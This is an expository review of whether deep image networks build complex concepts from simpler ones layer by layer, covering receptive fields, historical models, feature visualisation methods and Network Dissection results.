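# Do Deep Networks Build Complex Concepts from Simple Ones, Layer by Layer?

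## What the claim says, and the terms it needs

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "car", through a series of stages called layers. A training procedure, not a programmer, determines what each layer does by adjusting millions or billions of numbers until the outputs match the desired ones on a large set of examples. According to a widely repeated account, training produces lower layers (those nearest the input) that detect simple structures and higher layers that detect combinations of them. In a network that recognises cars, some units would detect edges, units in higher layers would combine edges into curves and curves into wheels, and units in still higher layers would combine wheels and windows into a car.

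The usual textbook statement of the claim comes from the review *Deep learning* by LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015). In their version, the first layer typically detects edges at particular places and orientations, the second typically detects small arrangements of edges, the third "may" assemble these into parts of familiar objects, and later layers "would" detect objects as combinations of parts. The wording is more cautious for the later layers. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023), a philosopher's review of the evidence, calls the account a "well-known story". It remains current. *Shallow to Deep* (2026), for example, reports a progression from edges to objects in large models that process images together with text.

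LeCun and his co-authors also claim that many natural signals are compositional hierarchies. In images, edges form motifs, motifs form parts, and parts form objects. Speech similarly builds from sounds to syllables to sentences. If that is right, a network could benefit from detecting features in the same order, but training would not necessarily lead it to do so. For example, a network might distinguish cars from other objects by the asphalt underneath them and never represent a wheel.

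### Layers, units and convolutions

A layer consists of units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple non-linear function. This function is often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive sums and replaces negative ones with zero: f(z) = max(0, z). The function's output is the unit's activation for that input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with each input.

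The non-linear step makes composition possible. Suppose three units in one layer each detect a different short edge, outputting 1 when it is present and 0 when it is absent. The three edges lie end to end, each tilted slightly from the last. A unit in the next layer that computes max(0, a + b + c − 2) is a crude curve detector, because it outputs 1 when all three edges are present and 0 when any is missing. Without the non-linear function, every unit in a stack of layers would compute a weighted sum of pixels, which a single layer could also do.

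Convolutional networks, the source of most of the evidence about images, restrict the connections further. Each unit takes its input from a small patch, often 3 by 3, and the network applies the same weights at every position. For example, nine weights might form three identical rows of −1, 0, 1. Their weighted sum is 3 on a patch whose left column is dark (0) and whose right column is bright (1), 0 on a uniform patch, and −3 on a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right. ReLU turns the −3 into 0, so these weights detect vertical edges where brightness rises from left to right. Convolution slides the weights across the whole image and produces a map of numbers, called a channel or feature map. Researchers who inspect such networks usually treat the whole channel as one unit, because it detects one pattern in many places. Pooling layers often sit between convolutions and keep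 only the largest activation in each small neighbourhood, so that a slight shift of the pattern leaves the output unchanged.

### How much of the input can affect a unit

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can affect it. In a first layer of 3-by-3 filters, that is a patch of 3 by 3 pixels. A second-layer unit depends on a 3-by-3 block of first-layer units whose patches overlap, and together these span 5 by 5 pixels. A third layer makes it 7 by 7, and every further layer adds two pixels to the width. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive the general rule for the width r:

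r = 1 + Σ (kₗ − 1) · s₁ · s₂ · … · sₗ₋₁

Here kₗ is the width of the filter in layer l, and s is the stride, the number of positions the filter moves at each step. Strides above 1 make the receptive field grow faster. If a 2-by-2 pooling layer with stride 2 sits between two 3-by-3 convolutions, the width is 1 + 2 + 1 + 4 = 8 instead of 5, and each later 3-by-3 layer adds four pixels. Araujo and colleagues calculate widths of 195 pixels for a version of AlexNet, 212 for VGG-16, 483 for the 50-layer ResNet and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. The last two widths exceed those of the images these networks normally process, so the top units in those two networks can depend on every pixel.

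This growth follows from the wiring alone, so a network with random weights has it too. It explains why a first-layer unit cannot detect a wheel sixty pixels across, but it is not evidence that any later unit does.

The formula also overstates how much the outer pixels matter. With three filters of width 3 along one dimension, the seven pixels in the field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 routes to the unit, so the middle pixel has seven times as many as either end. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) showed that in deep stacks the influence approaches a bell curve around the centre, and that the region with significant influence is a fraction of the theoretical field.

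ResNets, and most large networks since, contain residual connections. A residual connection adds a layer's output to its input, so that the next layer receives x + F(x) instead of F(x) alone. An edge feature from an early layer can then travel far up the network unchanged, and a late unit can combine a wheel with a plain edge. In a stack of ten such blocks a signal can pass through each block or around it, which gives 1,024 routes, and only one of them goes through all ten. A unit's layer number is thus an upper limit on how many blocks of processing lie behind it. (The width of 483 for ResNet-50 describes the route with the largest field.)

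Other kinds of network widen the receptive field differently. In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each position in a text can use information from all earlier positions within one layer. In a graph network, each layer updates a node's state using its neighbours' states. This step is called message passing, and it extends the field by one ring of neighbours per layer.

### Where the idea came from

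The layered picture is much older than the deep networks that made it famous. *Pandemonium* (Selfridge, 1959) proposed a pattern recogniser made of many nearly independent modules, called demons, that work in parallel. Each feature demon looks for one feature, such as a short straight line or a curve. Each cognitive demon stands for a whole pattern, such as the letter R, and in Selfridge's metaphor it shouts louder the more of its features are present. A decision demon then picks the loudest cognitive demon.

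Physiology supplied a similar scheme. In *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1962) recorded from single cells in forty anaesthetised cats while projecting patterns of light onto a screen. They defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina or visual field where light can influence its firing. Of 303 cortical cells, they classed 233 as simple. A simple cell has excitatory and inhibitory regions side by side. Many responded best to a bright slit at one place and one angle, and turning the slit by more than five to ten degrees usually weakened the response greatly or abolished it. The other 70 cells were complex, including one that fired for a horizontal slit almost anywhere in its receptive field.

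Hubel and Wiesel also proposed a wiring that would produce such cells. As *Artificial Visual System for Orientation Detection Based on Hubel–Wiesel Model* describes it, each simple cell receives input from several cells whose receptive fields lie along a line. Those cells are in the lateral geniculate body, the relay between eye and cortex. Complex cells come after simple cells in the chain, and "hypercomplex" cells come after complex cells.

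Kunihiko Fukushima turned this chain into a working simulation, the neocognitron, which he first described in Japanese in 1979. The English version, *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), describes a network that alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. Each S-cell detects a local combination of features from the layer below, using learned weights shared by all S-cells in the same plane. Each C-cell has fixed connections to a group of S-cells that detect the same feature at neighbouring positions, and responds strongly whenever at least one of them does. After repeated exposure to a set of unlabelled patterns, the network responded to each pattern with just one C-cell in the last layer, wherever the pattern appeared in the input. Some geniculate cells connect directly to complex cells, much like a residual connection, so Fukushima conceded that the biological hierarchy does not hold in its original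 form. He kept it as a description of the main stream of information.

LeCun and colleagues trace the convolution and pooling layers of modern networks directly to simple and complex cells. They write that the neocognitron lacked an algorithm that trains all layers together from labelled examples. Backpropagation does this by working backwards from the error at the output to find how each weight contributed. LeCun and others were training convolutional networks this way by 1989, and by the late 1990s one such system was reading over a tenth of all cheques in the United States. In 2012 deep convolutional networks, trained on about a million web images in 1,000 classes, almost halved the error rate of the best competing methods.

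Pandemonium and the neocognitron had the hierarchy by design. Whether training on photographs produces the same hierarchy in the layers of a far larger network is an empirical question, which researchers such as Zeiler and Fergus could begin to study once such networks existed.

### Four meanings of "higher"

Fukushima wrote that in the biological hierarchy, a cell at a higher stage tends to respond to a more complicated feature, has a larger receptive field, and is less sensitive to shifts in position. "Higher" also commonly has a fourth meaning, as when *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience* describes visual area V4 as higher than V1 because V4 represents categories of colour, while V1 represents only wavelength.

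"Higher" can mean covering more of the input, being built from earlier features, being more invariant (responding similarly to inputs that differ in irrelevant ways), or being closer to the categories people name. In the car example, all four increase together, though they don't have to.

A first-layer unit with random weights on every pixel covers the whole image, but it combines no earlier features, its activation changes when the picture shifts, and nobody could name what it responds to. A unit with a 1-by-1 filter combines several features at the same location. It might respond where a vertical edge and the colour green coincide and a horizontal edge is absent. That feature is fully composite, but its receptive field is no larger than those of its inputs, it is no more tolerant of shifts than they are, and it matches no ordinary category.

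Invariance doesn't require depth either. A first-layer unit with nine equal weights gives the same output however its nine input pixels are shuffled. Yet it covers no more of the image than an edge detector does, and the brightness it measures is no closer than an edge to a named category like "car". A unit that weighs red against green and blue at a single pixel does respond to a familiar named category, red, but it uses no earlier features and its output changes with the lighting.

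Each meaning therefore calls for its own evidence.

| "Higher" as | Would count for it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| covering more of the input | changing a distant pixel changes the activation | only pixels near the centre have a measurable effect |
| being composed of earlier features | a car unit has strong weights from wheel and window units, and silencing those units lowers its activation | the car unit responds as before with the wheel and window units silenced |
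| being more invariant | the activation holds steady as the car moves, turns or darkens, and stays low for other objects | the activation follows position, pose or lighting |
| being closer to named categories | the activation predicts people's labels on new images better than earlier layers do | an earlier layer does as well, or the images that activate the unit most have nothing nameable in common |

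The third row includes the proviso about other objects because a unit that always outputs the same number is perfectly invariant but useless. LeCun and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a Samoyed, a white dog that looks like a wolf. Two photographs of Samoyeds in different poses can differ in nearly every pixel, while photographs of a Samoyed and a wolf in the same pose differ in few. A useful feature has to ignore the large differences caused by pose but respond to the small ones that distinguish the dog from the wolf.

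Composition also comes in degrees. A car unit that adds up evidence for wheels and windows wherever they appear in the image is composing earlier features, but it would respond just as strongly to a heap of car parts. The claim suggests a stricter kind of composition, in which the arrangement of the parts also matters.

The claim that networks build complex concepts from simple ones is about composition, but people often support it with evidence for one of the other three meanings. For example, *Shallow to Deep* reports that the similarity between maps of edges in the image and the model's attention weights (how strongly it draws on each part of the image) is about 0.8 in the shallow layers and falls with depth, while the attention in layer 8 picks out whole objects. These results show what each layer's attention lines up with, but not whether the model computes the objects from the edges.

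Other papers use the same vocabulary for something different. *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2026) presents a hierarchy in which layer 1 responds to specific objects such as eggnog, layer 2 to things with a shared function, such as chains, padlocks and hooks, and layer 3 to surroundings such as water in the background. This order runs from specific to general, starting with objects that are easy to name. *Neural network initialization with nonlinear characteristics and information on hierarchical features* (2025) uses "hierarchical features" to mean a progression from low to high frequencies, and looks for it in a network that fits a single sine curve, which has no parts to assemble.

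Neuroscience has had the same trouble with the word "hierarchy" for longer. Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, distinguish at least four uses of it in their field. Their main example is a famous wiring diagram of the monkey's visual areas, which ranks the areas by the layers of cortex in which connections begin and end. Many viewers assume that it ranks them by distance from the eye, and that responses grow more complex towards the top, but the ranking predicts neither the timing of responses nor their complexity well.

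### What one can read from a layer, and what the network uses

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations. To test a layer for the concept "wheel", a researcher records its activations for many images with and without wheels, fits a weighted sum of the activations that separates the two groups, and checks it on new images. High accuracy means that a weighted sum is enough to recover the concept from that layer.

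Superposition occurs when a layer stores more features than it has units. Each feature corresponds to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of activation across many units. These patterns overlap, but this does little harm as long as few features are present at once. Superposition would produce some units that respond to unrelated things, like the mixed cat-and-car unit that Räz cites, so we couldn't describe such a unit as detecting any one thing.

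A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. It rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary, which often has many more entries than the layer has units. They then inspect the dictionary entries instead of the units.

All of these can find a concept that the network does not use. A photograph of a wheel contains the information that a wheel is there, and some of that information survives almost any transformation, including a layer of random weights. A probe may therefore detect "wheel" in a layer even though the network recognises the car by its windows or by the road. A linear probe can also miss a concept that the network does use, because later layers are non-linear and may extract something that no single weighted sum can. The name people give a concept may also not match what the network responds to.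 Räz points out that where people see a plane, the network may be responding to a shiny tube with horizontal bars, since both descriptions fit the same region of the image.

To find out whether the network uses a concept, a researcher has to intervene on its activations. The researcher removes the wheel direction from them, or adds it to the activations for an image without wheels, then runs the remaining layers and checks whether the score for "car" changes. The effect of removing the wheel direction also has to be compared with the effect of removing another direction of similar size, because almost any large enough disturbance will lower the score.

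## Pictures of what activates each layer

The weights of a first-layer unit multiply pixels, so a researcher can print them as a small image and see the edge or colour that the unit detects. The weights of a third-layer unit multiply the outputs of second-layer units, so printing them gives nothing recognisable. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made pictures for higher layers by tracing an activation back to the pixels that produced it. Another method, activation maximisation, starts from a blank or random image and changes it until the unit responds strongly. Many people get their idea of what layers do from these two kinds of picture.

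### Running the network backwards

Zeiler and Fergus trained a network with eight layers, five of them convolutional, on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. To see what had activated a unit, they attached a deconvolutional network (deconvnet), which undoes the layers one at a time. It needs no training because it reuses the original network's weights.

1. Run a photograph through the network up to the chosen layer. Wherever a pooling layer keeps the largest activation in a neighbourhood, store its position. Zeiler and Fergus call these stored positions switches.
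2. Keep the one activation of interest and set all others in that layer to zero.
3. Unpool. If the largest of four activations was at the top right, put the returning value at the top right and zeros in the other three places.
4. Apply ReLU to the returning values.
5. Filter with the same weights in reverse, so that each activation paints a copy of its own filter onto the layer below, scaled by the activation's size.
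6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 until the pixels.

The vertical-edge filter has three rows of −1, 0, 1. If its activation is 3, multiplying the filter by 3 gives three rows of −3, 0, 3, a patch that is dark on the left and bright on the right. For a filter in a higher layer, the multiplied copy is a pattern of activations in the layer below, and the next round turns each of those activations into a pattern one layer further down.

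*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) showed that the deconvnet's calculation is almost the same as backpropagation, which finds how much the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. They differ at the ReLU steps, where backpropagation blocks the returning signal if the ReLU's input was negative on the forward pass, while the deconvnet blocks it if the returning signal is itself negative.

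### From corners to keyboards

Zeiler and Fergus took a random subset of units in layers 2 to 5, found each unit's nine strongest activations across the validation images, and projected each activation down to pixels. In layer 2 they saw corners and other combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 had textures, such as mesh patterns, and text. Layer 4 was more specific to certain classes, with dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 had entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in widely varying poses.

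Growing receptive fields account for part of this progression, but they don't explain why a layer-5 unit responds to dogs in many poses rather than to some arbitrary large pattern. Some units also don't fit the progression. One layer-5 unit responded to the grass in the background of its nine patches, which seemed to have little in common until the projections showed what the unit was responding to.

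In separate tests, Zeiler and Fergus found that the later layers of this network were also "higher" in two other senses: they were more invariant and closer to named categories. To test invariance, they shifted, rotated and rescaled five images and measured how much each layer's activations changed. Small transformations had a large effect on the first layer and a much smaller one on the seventh, although the output was generally not stable under rotation. They also trained linear probes on each layer to classify photographs from another collection, Caltech-256. Accuracy rose from 24.6% with layer 1 to 39.6%, 46.0%, 51.3% and 65.6% with layers 2 to 5, and reached 71.7% with layer 7.

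"Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks" lists compositionality among the properties its pictures reveal, but the evidence for this one is weaker. Each picture shows what activates a single unit. A dog's face in layer 4 could be built from things like a mesh pattern in layer 3, but the pictures don't show whether it is. Finding out requires inspecting the weights between units, as later work on circuits in the network InceptionV1 did.

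Another of their experiments shows that what activates a unit most can differ from what the classifier relies on. They slid a grey square across an image and recorded the activation of the strongest layer-5 unit and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, covering the dog's face lowered both, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball" because the picture also contained a ball. In a photograph of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, while the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel.

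The order in which layers settle during training also fits the layered account. Zeiler and Fergus saved pictures of the strongest activations at eight points between the first and the 64th epoch (an epoch is one pass through the training images). The lower layers converged within a few epochs, while the upper ones only developed after 40 to 50. This would be expected if upper units can only form once the parts they combine are stable, but the experiment does not rule out the possibility that upper layers simply train more slowly.

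Zeiler and Fergus also used the pictures to improve their network, which they based on AlexNet, a network from 2012. In a copy of AlexNet, they saw that the first-layer filters picked up very fine and very coarse patterns but little in between, and that the second layer contained artefacts. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 pixels wide to 7 and moved them across the image 2 pixels at a time instead of 4. The error rate (how often the right label is missing from the network's five best guesses) fell from about 18% to 16.5%.

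### Edges in the third layer

A year later, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, trained a network with twelve convolutional layers and no max-pooling on ImageNet. Gabor filters, small patches of parallel light and dark stripes that respond to edges at one angle, usually appear in the first layer, but in this network they appeared only in the third. The third layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network already responded to textures and text.

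The network's design may explain this. Its first layer has 11-by-11 filters and its second has 1-by-1 filters, which take in no new pixels. The third layer has 3-by-3 filters, and because the first layer moves four pixels at a time, a third-layer unit covers a patch 11 + 2 × 4 = 19 pixels wide. That is still far too small for most objects, and training apparently spread edge detection across the three layers. The network's accuracy was close to AlexNet's (41.2% against 40.7% error when only the best guess counts), so a network can recognise objects about equally well without edge detectors in layer 1.

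A layer's number means little when comparing networks, partly because people count layers differently. Zeiler and Fergus treat a convolution together with its pooling and normalisation as one layer, while Springenberg and colleagues number every convolution. Within one network, edge-like features do come before textures and objects, but this order holds only loosely in networks with residual connections.

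### Growing an image from nothing

The deconvnet needs a photograph to start from. Activation maximisation does not. Simonyan and colleagues credit the idea to Erhan and others, who published it in 2009, and applied it to the class scores of an ImageNet network. They look for the image I that maximises

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S(I) is the score of the class (or the activation of any other unit), ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values, and λ sets how heavily large values count against the image. The search begins with an image of zeros. Backpropagation gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the total rises, every pixel moves a small step that way, and the process repeats. This is gradient ascent. It resembles training with the roles exchanged, since the weights stay fixed and the input changes. At the end they add the average training image, because their network takes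 its inputs with that average removed.

For a single linear filter, S(I) = w · I, and the score minus the penalty is highest where w − 2λI = 0. The best image is therefore I = w/(2λ), a scaled copy of the filter. Without the penalty there is no best image, because doubling the contrast doubles the score.

In a deep network the score has many local peaks, and many of the images at those peaks look like noise or endlessly repeated fragments, so researchers have added stronger constraints. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) summarises this history. Some constraints penalise differences between neighbouring pixels or blur the image between steps. Others require the image to keep its effect when shifted or rotated. A widely used method from Olah and others (2017) adjusts the image's frequencies instead of its pixels. MACO, a 2023 method, sets the strength of each frequency to match a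 typical photograph and adjusts only the phases. Each constraint makes the pictures easier to recognise by building in something about how photographs look, which makes it harder to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

With such methods, too, lower layers tend to yield stripes, colours and textures, and higher layers parts of objects and whole objects.

### How much of the picture comes from the photograph

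The deconvnet has the same difficulty because its switches come from one particular input photograph. As Springenberg and colleagues point out, this means the method does not directly show what the unit has learned. Their network had no pooling and so needed no switches. Without switches, the deconvnet still worked for the lowest layers but gave no sharp, recognisable structure higher up. They suggest this is because higher units are more invariant and have no single preferred pattern to reconstruct. They proposed guided backpropagation, which blocks the returning signal wherever either the deconvnet or ordinary backpropagation would block it, and got much clearer pictures.

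Clearer pictures are not always more informative. In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (2018), Nie, Zhang and Patel gave a trained VGG-16 network a photograph of a tabby cat and projected the scores for different classes back to pixels. Ordinary backpropagation produced noisy maps that changed greatly with the class, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produced clean pictures that stayed almost the same.

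They also proved that in a three-layer network with random weights and enough filters, guided backpropagation approximately returns the input image, so an untrained network can produce a crisp picture of a cat. The method uses only filters that responded positively to a patch, so each of them resembles the patch slightly and is otherwise random. When it adds many of them with positive weights, the random parts cancel and the patch remains. Max-pooling makes the deconvnet behave similarly.

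This makes the detail in a layer-5 picture weaker evidence of the detail that the unit detects. The projection doesn't affect which photographs are chosen, so if a unit's nine strongest activations all come from photographs of dogs, that finding still holds. The grey-square test also supports the rough location of what the unit detects, since activity dropped strongly when the square covered the region shown in the projection.

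### Do the pictures help people predict a unit?

Both methods show only what activates a unit most strongly. A unit whose nine best images show dog faces might reach 70% of its maximum for something else, and the pictures would not show it. Zeiler and Fergus drew units at random, but they described each layer through a few examples and did not count how many units fit the description, whereas Network Dissection later did.

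Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested these worries in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images for a unit of InceptionV1 and then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthetic images made by Olah's method and 92% of the time with ordinary photographs that activate the unit strongly or weakly, compared with 50% for guessing. Performance was reasonably high across most layers, and participants did not do significantly better on units that the experimenters had picked as easy to interpret than on random ones. The synthetic images therefore help people predict which photographs activate a unit, though ordinary photographs help more. But this was the easiest version of the task, because the two photographs in each trial came from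 opposite extremes of the unit's activation range.

Supporters of synthetic images argued that an optimised image should contain only what drives the unit, whereas photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always include dogs' faces too. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 online participants. In each trial, participants saw one photograph twice, with a square covering a different region each time, and judged which version activated the unit more. They were right 60% of the time with no reference images, about 67% with synthetic ones and between 66% and 67% with the alternatives, including photographs, so the synthetic images did not show the expected causal advantage.

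### Misleading pictures and a proof

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks whose pictures misrepresent what activates them. Optimised images differ from photographs at every stage of the optimisation, so a modified network can process the two differently. In one altered InceptionV1, activation maximisation on the last layer produced arbitrary images, such as the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 units of one layer yield nearly the same picture without changing the network's accuracy. They concede that such tampering may rarely be realistic. It matters mainly to outside auditors, and as proof that a network's pictures can fail to match its behaviour.

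Geirhos and colleagues tested ordinary networks by reasoning that if an optimised "cat" image explains how a network processes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in each layer as photographs of cats do. They measured the similarity of activations layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of InceptionV1, and the similarity rose only in the last third. This casts serious doubt on pictures of whole classes as explanations. It bears less directly on the layered account, which rests on pictures of units in the middle layers, because the test covered only units in the last layer, where the correct class is known.

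Their third argument is mathematical. Suppose someone knows which images give a unit its highest and lowest activation, and both values. No rule for predicting the unit's response to other images from this information can guarantee an error smaller than half the range, and always guessing the midpoint does as well as that. This holds even if the person knows that the unit belongs to a neural network. But the result is about the worst possible unit, which may not resemble the units that training produces. Borowski's participants, who scored 82%, did far better than the worst case.

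Geirhos and colleagues still recommend feature visualisation for forming hypotheses, but not for confirming them, and always alongside real images. They note that people can manipulate the selection of real images too. Olah and colleagues had already written in 2017 that feature visualisation alone would never give a fully satisfactory understanding.

### Practice in 2025 and 2026

Görgün and colleagues' method, VITAL, adjusts an image until its activations in several layers have the same distribution as those for a set of real reference images, instead of maximising the activation. This discourages repetitive patterns. VITAL also weights each activation by its relevance to the target unit, to keep grass, for example, out of the picture for a unit that responds to birds' beaks. To test the pictures, they used a separate image model, CLIP, to classify them. For a ResNet-50, CLIP identified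 the correct class for 67% of VITAL's pictures, 13% of MACO's and 69% of real photographs. VITAL's pictures also did best in a study with 58 people. But much of the realism comes from the reference images, so it is again unclear how much of each picture reflects the network and how much the photographs. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) extends activation maximisation to the intermediate layers of both convolutional networks and vision transformers.

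Other researchers have moved from units to the dictionary features of sparse autoencoders, but they usually still interpret each feature from the images that activate it most strongly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) instead feed a blank white image to a vision model, switch on one feature inside it, and have an attached language model describe the result.

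*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) also alters activations, but then turns them back into an image. It focuses on features that are active in the same places, such as the colour and the texture of the same feathers. For one feature, the images that activated it most suggested pale tail feathers, but also a tail pose or a bird in flight. Increasing the feature's activation made the tail whiter.

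Each test measured the benefit on 1,000 features by having a language model predict which of two similar images activates a feature more. For the vision model DINOv3 and photographs of birds, the top-activating images alone gave 66.3% accuracy. Adding images with low activation raised this to 73.0%, and adding the reconstructions raised it to 74.8%, so most of the gain came from the low-activation images. On the broader ImageNet classes, the reconstructions slightly lowered accuracy for DINOv3, from 76.9% to 76.2%.

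Gu and colleagues also use gradients to link a feature of the vector that summarises the whole image to the features of small image patches, one layer earlier, that influence it. For one image-level feature, these patch features included the object's presence, colour and shape. When they changed the selected patch features together, the image-level feature moved in the intended direction in 87% of cases. With more than 32 patch features, it also moved more, relative to other image-level features, than when they pushed the patches straight along the gradient. This is closer to evidence of composition than a picture of any single unit, but it covers only the last step of the network.

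## Matching units to labelled concepts, layer by layer

Zeiler and Fergus described each layer from a small sample of pictures. To count how many units fit such a description, researchers need images in which people have marked the concepts, and a rule for deciding when a unit matches a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) supplied both and applied them to image networks of several designs.

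### Scoring a unit against labelled pixels

The Broden image collection merges five existing datasets. Its labels cover 584 kinds of object, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels apply to whole images. A pixel can have several labels, so one on a black cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

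The method scores a unit by how well its strongest activations outline a concept.

1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's map of activations.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the image and keep the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask, M.
4. Compare the mask with the pixels L that have a given label, using the intersection over union (IoU):

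IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|

The sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category. A score of 1 means the mask and the label coincide everywhere, and 0 means they never overlap. Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best-scoring concept if that score is above 0.04. They then count how many different concepts have a detector in each layer.

In a toy dataset of 400,000 pixels, the unit's mask covers 2,000 pixels (0.5%). Wheels cover 3,000 pixels, 600 of them inside the mask, so the union is 2,000 + 3,000 − 600 = 4,400 pixels and the IoU is 600/4,400 = 0.14. Black covers 100,000 pixels, 1,800 of them inside the mask, so the IoU is 1,800/100,200 = 0.02. The method labels the unit "wheel", although 90% of its mask is black and only 30% is wheel.

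### What changes with depth

Bau and colleagues checked Network Dissection's labels against people's judgement, using an AlexNet trained to classify photographs of places (the Places205 dataset). In an earlier study, people had looked at the image patches that activated each unit most and described them in a short phrase. A unit counted as interpretable if other people agreed with its phrase. New raters then saw 15 images with the unit's strongest regions highlighted and judged whether a label, either the human phrase or one from Network Dissection, described most of those regions.

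Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) also sort the interpretable units by category in a longer account of the same work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*.

| Convolutional layer | Interpretable units | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene | Network Dissection labels judged descriptive | Human phrases judged descriptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
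| 1 | 57 of 96 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 37% | 82% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 | 56% | 76% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 | 54% | 83% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 | 59% | 82% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 | 71% | 91% |

Colour units fall from 63% of the interpretable units in the first layer to 6% in the fifth, while object units rise from 4% to 59%. Texture units peak at 42% in the second layer. This is the expected order, and it holds across all the interpretable units in each layer. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) reports that most object detectors in a VGG-16 scene classifier appear in the last convolutional layers. One of them detects aeroplanes,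 although the training data had no labels for objects.

If networks assembled objects from parts, as the textbook story says, part detectors should become common in an earlier layer than object detectors. In this AlexNet, however, object units outnumber part units in every layer, and the second layer has 22 object units and no part units. Broden has fewer labels for parts than for objects, which may explain some of the shortage of part units. Even so, the counts are much better evidence for a progression from colours and textures to objects than for one from parts to objects.

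The order also depends on what the network has to learn. Depth may make object detectors possible, but they also have to be useful for the training task. Bau and colleagues tested AlexNets trained without human labels, for example by predicting the order of video frames. Even in the fifth layer, these networks had many texture detectors and relatively few object detectors. A network trained to colour grey photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

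### Does the list of labels favour the upper layers?

Broden has 584 labels for objects and none for an edge at a particular angle. A first-layer unit that detects such an edge can at best match a colour or a texture like "striped". Räz sees this as a case of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument, which holds that the best hypothesis on a list may be false because the true one is not on the list.

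The ratings suggest the effect is large. Raters accepted 37% of Network Dissection's labels in the first layer and 71% in the fifth. They accepted 82% and 91% of the human phrases, which could use any words. The gap between the two shrank from 45 percentage points to 20, so most of the improvement in the automatic labels seems to reflect how well the method can describe each layer. Bau and colleagues write that Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the lowest units.

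The score is also biased against colours. If a mask covers 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers a larger share p, the IoU cannot exceed 0.005/p. Broden's eleven colours divide all the pixels among them, so the average colour covers 9% and has a ceiling of 0.055. A common colour could cover more than an eighth of the pixels, in which case even a perfect detector of it could not reach the 0.04 needed to pass the test.

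These biases hide low-level features, but they can't explain why object detectors are rare in the first layer and common in the fifth, because the same 584 object labels were available for both. The rise in object detectors is therefore more trustworthy than the rise in the total number of labelled units. When people described units in their own words, the share of interpretable units also rose overall, from 59% in the first layer to 76% in the fifth, with a dip to 49% in the second. But people, too, may find objects easier to name than patterns.

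### Rotating the units

With over a thousand labels to choose from, some units will match one by luck. Some earlier work had also suggested that any random mixture of a layer's units might match a concept about as well as a single unit does. To test this, Bau and colleagues replaced the activations f(x) of the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with Q f(x), where Q is a random rotation in 256 dimensions, so that each new unit is a weighted sum of all the old ones.

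Rotating two units, a and b, by 45 degrees gives (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2. If a responds to lamps and b to beds, the first new unit responds to both, and the second responds positively to beds and negatively to lamps. No information is lost, because rotating back recovers a and b exactly, and the next layer could include that reverse rotation in its weights.

After the full rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and partial rotations had smaller effects. So single units matched about five times as many concepts as random directions did. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on AlexNets trained on two other datasets and again saw a drop. They also retrained the layers above a rotated and an unrotated version of the same activations. The network reached 51.7% accuracy with the rotation and 51.9% without it.

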